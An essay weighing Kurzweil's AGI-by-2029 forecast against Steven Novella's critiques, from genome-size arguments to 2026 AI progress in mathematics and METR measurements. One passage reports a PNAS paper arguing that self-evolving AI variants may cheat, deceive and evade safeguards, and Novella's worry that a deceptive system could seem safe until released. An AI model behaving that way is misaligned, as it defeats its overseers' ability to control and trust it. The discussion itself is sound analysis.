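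Novella considers the most generous reading of Kurzweil, that he wants to separate the brain's general design from the memories stored in it, as one separates a computer from its software. Ganapati's article supports this reading, since Kurzweil says there that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it and gave it knowledge. Novella answers that experience also shapes the design by helping to determine which neurons connect, so the genome cannot set a limit even on the generic human brain.

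Myers compared the genome to a seed that starts a process, with later interactions adding information. The size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He said Kurzweil's reasoning was like counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple. A perfect emulator of the processor would not include the games.

Kurzweil called his point "an argument from information theory", and as such it is partly right. A short program can print a million digits of pi, which look random although a few lines of code describe them completely. In the same way, a small genome could produce a complicated brain without any further information, if the process of growth were fixed. But growth also depends on other sources:

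information in the brain ≤ genome + the rest of the cell and its chemistry + input and chance events during development

Kurzweil's 50 million bytes cover only the genome, and the other terms may be much larger. In Ganapati's article, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha estimates that simulating the human brain would need 3.2 petabytes of memory, 64 million times the size of the compressed genome. That figure measures storage, and much of the stored pattern could be redundant, but it shows that a description of a finished brain can be far larger than the instructions for growing one.

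The example of pi also shows why a short description may not help much with reverse engineering. A known program can easily produce the digits, but someone who sees only the digits may never find it. Neuroscientists are in roughly that position, because they have the genome but lack most of the rules by which cells turn it into a brain.

A more modest version of Kurzweil's argument survives. The genetic part of the instructions is compact, so engineers may not have to write trillions of lines by hand if they can build a system that learns. In artificial neural networks, for example, a fairly short program specifies the design, and training produces a far larger set of connection weights. Novella's point about experience does not rule this out, because engineers could give a simulated brain light, sound and a body to move. But they would still need to know how a real brain changes in response,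 and the size of the genome doesn't indicate when they will find out.

### Repeated modules

Kurzweil also argued that the brain repeats the same parts. He said the cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times. The cortex, which he credited with symbolic thought, repeats a more complex pattern-recognition module about a billion times. He acknowledged that the connections between modules contain information, but said they too were massively redundant.

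Novella agrees that the brain repeats patterns billions of times, but denies that a description of one module, plus an instruction to repeat it, is enough to describe the cortex. Each copy has its own meaningful connections to other brain regions and to the body. Myers makes the same point about pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, which share a recognizable form but differ from one another. He argues that a brain built from identical copies would not work, and that the genome does not specify the differences.

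Kurzweil's argument requires the connections between neurons to follow a few general rules, and Novella thinks this may be nearly true in some brain regions. In the primary visual cortex, neurons form a grid that corresponds to the field of view. Scientists have made the most progress in reverse engineering such regions, which Novella calls "the lowest hanging fruit". Regions involved in abstract thought and planning have no such simple map. Nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a word and links it to its spelling, pronunciation, meaning and associated memories.

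This is a change of emphasis from 2008, when Novella used Poggio's model of the visual system as evidence that brain research would supply the software for AI. He now warns against treating vision as representative. He says scientists don't yet know how complex abstract thought is, not that it is too complex to model, and he calls it "utter folly" to predict how long the problem will take. His objection applies to late dates as well as early ones, and he offers no date of his own.

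Novella places himself between Kurzweil and Myers on predicting the future, but closer to Myers overall. He thinks Kurzweil misunderstands the brain and its development in ways that are fatal to his arguments, and advises him to check his ideas with neuroscientists. Here Novella overlooks Sejnowski, who had endorsed the figure of a million lines of code in the article that started the quarrel, though one expert's agreement does not make the reasoning sound. Novella also finds Myers too harsh and unwilling to give Kurzweil credit for what he gets right. He thinks Kurzweil mixes interesting insights with serious flaws "that border on crankery", and says he would not casually dismiss him.

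## Novella on large language models, and how the two forecasts stand in 2026

In 2010 Novella called it "utter folly" to predict how long the problem of abstract thought would take to solve. In 2022 he and his brothers Bob and Jay published *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future*, a book about predicting the future. His blog post announcing it, which has the same title (Novella, 2022), describes the book's list of "futurism fallacies", the errors that forecasters keep making. One is to extend current trends indefinitely. Novella says history rarely follows such projections, because new inventions, changing priorities and cultural change alter its course.

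This is his old objection to Kurzweil in a general form, but in the same post Novella agrees with Kurzweil on an important point, that the pace of technological advance is accelerating. He compares forecasting to the study of weather and climate. Nobody can predict the details far ahead, but broad predictions are possible, and this acceleration is one of his. He names AI among the emerging technologies most likely to have a profound impact.

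Novella trusts forecasts that spread the probability over decades, as his own does for fusion power. He considers fusion unlikely within 20 years, as likely as not within 50 and almost certain within 100. This suits a problem with unknown obstacles better than naming a single year. He declines to say which design will win, because a method that fires projectiles at falling fuel targets had just surprised him and Bob. The post gives no similar probabilities for AI.

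In a summary of their book, the three Novella brothers write that a possible technology may never arrive because an easier one does the same job. They also expect biology and machines to merge gradually, and suggest that this may make the question of a robot apocalypse obsolete. Kurzweil predicts a similar merger in the 2030s and 2040s, but the brothers give no date.

### Goertzel's three to eight years

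OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the book came out, and the success of LLMs encouraged some researchers to predict AGI within a few years. In *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2024), Novella responds to one of them, Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularized the term AGI. Goertzel had said that AGI and a superintelligent Singularity would arrive within three to eight years, probably by 2030 and possibly by 2027. Novella, writing as a non-expert who follows the field closely, finds this far too optimistic, though he allows that Goertzel may know of research that he does not.

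Goertzel bases part of his argument on the recent exponential growth of narrow AI (AI built for a limited range of tasks). He concedes that LLMs are not on a path to AGI, and cites them only to show how fast the technology is moving. Novella replies that rapid growth in one technology at one time does not establish a rule for all technology, because some technologies hit roadblocks or peak. He rejects Goertzel's appeal to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns for the same reason. He points out that the hydrogen economy people expected 20 years earlier has not arrived, and that airliners have not become faster in 50 years.

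Kurzweil's claim covers information technologies, so these examples don't address it. Speech recognition, Novella's example in 2010, was a fairer test. The airliners still illustrate a point from the 2022 book. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, when airlines gave it up because it cost too much to run, even though engineers knew how to build it. AI could stall similarly if each improvement became too expensive to be worth buying.

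Novella finds Goertzel's remaining argument the most convincing because it concerns a specific design. Goertzel is developing OpenCog Hyperon and MeTTa, a programming language for AGI, and hopes to build AGI by joining many narrow systems together. Novella considers this viable. If about 20 systems each handled one part of cognition, and the output of one became the input of another, the network would work somewhat like a brain. But nobody knows whether general intelligence would emerge from it or it would remain a set of narrow systems running in parallel. Novella does not think biology has any special ingredient. He thinks scientists do not yet know everything that AGI requires, so a date a few years away is "a huge leap".

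Novella also criticizes Goertzel for saying that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits. He calls this a "pretty damning admission" that the extrapolations mean very little. That is too harsh, because Goertzel was naming a way he could be wrong, and the remark damages his forecast only if he thinks AGI is likely to need such a computer.

In 2024, Novella guessed that AGI was 20 to 30 years away, between 2044 and 2054. That range includes 2050, the date he reached in 2008 by doubling the wait until 2029, so his estimate stayed about the same after sixteen years of progress in AI. Doubling the five years left in 2024 would have given 2034. He does not explain how he chose the new range.

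He adds that AGI will probably come "both slower and faster than we predict". He means that it will take longer than the optimists say but will then arrive quickly and surprise people, as LLMs did. The second half of this prediction weakens the first, because if AGI is likely to surprise even people who follow the field closely, the lack of visible signs in 2024 was poor evidence that it was decades away.

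Goertzel expects that an AGI able to rewrite its own code would rapidly become superintelligent. Novella accepts this in theory but says hardware and the supply of training data also limit what a system can do. He grants that people could use AGI to improve AGI, so these limits would slow Kurzweil's feedback loop but not necessarily stop it. He considers the idea of a Singularity "a bit subjective" and thinks nobody will know whether one is happening until it comes.

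Much of the post repeats Novella's arguments from 2008 to 2010 that machines can in principle think, that exponential growth is not a general law, and that gaps in understanding make predicted dates unreliable. His points about training data and linked narrow systems are new. The largest change is in how he uses the brain. In 2008 he expected brain research and AI to merge into a single program, and in 2010 the brain's complexity was his main reason for doubting Kurzweil. In 2024 he uses the brain mostly as an analogy for how specialized systems could work together, though he still counts the origin of sentience among the unknowns.

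### Softer language, but no new date

Nine months later Novella sounded less certain that AGI was far away. NeuroLogica Blog's *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) discusses a claim by Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI that AI had already reached AGI and that the company's o1 model made this even clearer. Kazemi's standard was "better than most humans at most tasks". Novella finds the claim somewhat reasonable under that definition, but he prefers to call LLMs a "multi-purpose ANI" (artificial narrow intelligence). He adds that he could be wrong and that "we may be really close" to AGI. He does not mention or withdraw his estimate of 20 to 30 years. The remark changes his tone more than his forecast, because he can consistently think that AGI is probably decades away but possibly very near.

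Novella gives two main reasons for denying that LLMs are AGI. They are brittle, meaning that a user can easily make them fail by pushing them beyond what they handle well, and they depend on human work. An image generator imitates patterns it learned from human artists, so he asks how it could be better than humans at art. The second reason is weaker, because people also learn from other people, and Novella himself wrote in May 2026 that human ideas are "mostly derivative". He also suggests reserving the term AGI for an AI that can derive new knowledge from a general understanding of the world. This standard is more useful because part of it can be tested.

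By spring 2026 he was writing more about the dangers of AI than about its timeline. In NeuroLogica Blog's *AI May Disrupt The Internet* (2026), he calls recent progress rapid enough to make AI a disruptive technology. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. He repeats Anthropic's estimate that its competitors were 12 to 18 months behind. A later review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group, was more modest. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Novella compares AI to nuclear weapons and calls for international standards, much as he called for enforceable agreements in 2014.

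Two weeks later, NeuroLogica Blog's *Evolving AI* (2026) discussed a paper in the journal PNAS about AI that evolves. The paper distinguishes two cases. In the first, programmers choose which versions of a system to copy, as breeders choose animals, and so keep some control. In the second, the system produces and selects its own variants. Selection then favors the variants that copy themselves best, even if they cheat or deceive, and any safeguard favors variants that get around it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Novella thinks AI could evolve much faster than bacteria because it could test billions of possibilities in moments and direct its own changes.

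The argument bears on Michael Vassar's assurance, on the podcast in 2009, that a self-improving AI would keep its original goals, which he limited to a single AI with no randomness in its design. A population of varying systems meets neither condition, so the questioner's worry about a harmless machine becoming dangerous applies more strongly to it. The PNAS paper recommends running such systems only in isolation from the outside world. Novella wonders whether a deceptive system could appear safe until its makers released it.

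The same post contains his clearest recent statement about timing. He rejects both the view that AI is all hype and the promises of technology executives. He writes that a hyped technology will often take longer than its promoters say but eventually exceed their claims. He applied almost exactly the same rule to computers in 2007. Neither post gives a date for AGI.

Novella does not give one in his NeuroLogica Blog post *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) either. The post replies to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had concluded that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is probably conscious. Novella argues that LLMs imitate language without thinking and remain "fragile, like all narrow AIs". As a test, he asked ChatGPT whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. It recommended walking, which would leave the car at home, but recommended driving when he reworded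 the question slightly. He concludes from these answers that it was not thinking.

One answer to each wording is not enough to support that conclusion. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so he would have to ask each version many times to show that the wording mattered. People also overlook obvious facts when a question draws their attention elsewhere. The example does show that an LLM capable of impressive work could still make an elementary mistake in May 2026.

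Novella expects such mistakes to become rarer and perhaps to disappear. Even then, he says, an LLM would not be thinking, just as a magician whose tricks nobody can detect is not performing real magic. This moves the argument away from Kurzweil's forecast, which is about what AI can do. An LLM that no longer made such mistakes on any cognitive task would count as AGI under Kurzweil's definition, whether or not it was thinking.

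### How accurate Kurzweil has been

Novella said in March 2024 that Kurzweil had a reputation for overly optimistic predictions about computers. In 2010, Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that figure and notes that some independent estimates are much lower. It credits him with correctly predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000; IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. It also credits him with correctly predicting in 1999 that drones would be common in war by 2009.

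The 86 percent is about 127 of the 147 predictions in his own review, about a dozen more than he graded entirely correct. The score therefore depends on how a grader treats predictions that partly came true. For example, a stricter grader would mark his dictation forecast wrong because it predicted that most text would be dictated.

Even an undisputed 86 percent would be weak evidence for the 2029 forecast. Kurzweil made the predictions for 2009 only ten years in advance, in 1999, the same year he first published his forecast of human-level AI thirty years later. The chess prediction also favors him because Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and the growth of computing power is a good guide to when that becomes possible. Dictation arrived later than he predicted, and it needed better methods as well as faster chips.

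Novella made fewer predictions that can be checked than Kurzweil did. In 2008 he imagined AI passing the Turing test in the "not-too-distant future", and when Dawkins wrote in 2026 that LLMs could pass it, Novella disputed only what passing it would prove. But "not-too-distant" could describe almost any date, and Novella had criticized Kurzweil for the same vagueness in forecasting that scientists would understand the brain's "basic functions".

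### AI progress to December 2026

The strongest new evidence about AI's abilities comes from mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On December 2 Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. An internal model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

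These results meet part of Novella's December 2024 standard, because they are new knowledge and no human had written the answers down. They also weaken his argument that a system trained on human work cannot surpass it. They do not show the "general understanding of the world" that his standard also requires, and mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The resulting 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, or about 9 percent, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Few if any human mathematicians could match that range,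 but the model made no reported progress on most of the problems.

A proof shows what AI can do at one moment, so it is weaker evidence of exponential progress than measurements over time. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* cites one such measurement from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of programming tasks by how long they take people, and the length that models can complete has been doubling every few months. This is closer to the evidence Kurzweil needs than a chart of chip prices, because it measures ability directly. But the curve covers only programming, and no point on it is defined as human-level, so it can't be used to predict a date for AGI.

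In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI that helped with the research. This resembles Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which better technology raises the rate of exponential growth. Data on the price of computing had provided little evidence for that loop. The new evidence is narrower because it covers one company over a short period, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. The loop might also slow if hardware or training data ran short, as Novella argued in 2024.

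A second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), used data from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) on how badly the company's models predict unseen text, in this case its own code. This error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relation between computing power and error would suggest a slowdown. Novella's model of diminishing returns does not fit this period well. If each gain takes more work than the last, progress can accelerate only when effort grows faster than the difficulty. AI that contributes to research could make effort grow that fast for a time, so the result does not rule out diminishing returns later.

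One weakness of the models that matters for human-level AI is their tendency to guess when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. An educated person who guessed that often would be an unreliable colleague. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4 percent in the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), so frequent guessing does not seem unavoidable in LLMs. Novella is right that current systems are fragile, but this weakness varies too much between models to support a forecast of 20 to 30 years.

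Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a Nature comment, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that by reasonable standards there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their standard as reasoning, learning and solving problems at levels comparable to humans. Kurzweil's standard is higher because it covers every cognitive task, and Novella's is higher still because he also wants real understanding.

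Engineers achieved all of this without reverse engineering the brain. The dispute between Kurzweil and Novella over genomes and repeated modules therefore concerns one route to human-level AI, and the field has mostly taken another. Novella can no longer use the brain's complexity as a general argument against an early date, and Kurzweil does not need his estimate of a million lines of code. Neuroscience still matters to Novella's question about machine consciousness, because he expects it to show what to look for inside a machine. It also matters to Kurzweil's plan to connect brains to computers in the 2030s.

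At the end of 2026, Kurzweil's forecast of AGI by 2029 has three years left, and Novella's range does not begin until 2044. Both forecasts would be wrong if AGI arrived between those dates. If it arrived in 2035, for example, Kurzweil's forecast would have been six years too early and Novella's at least nine years too late.
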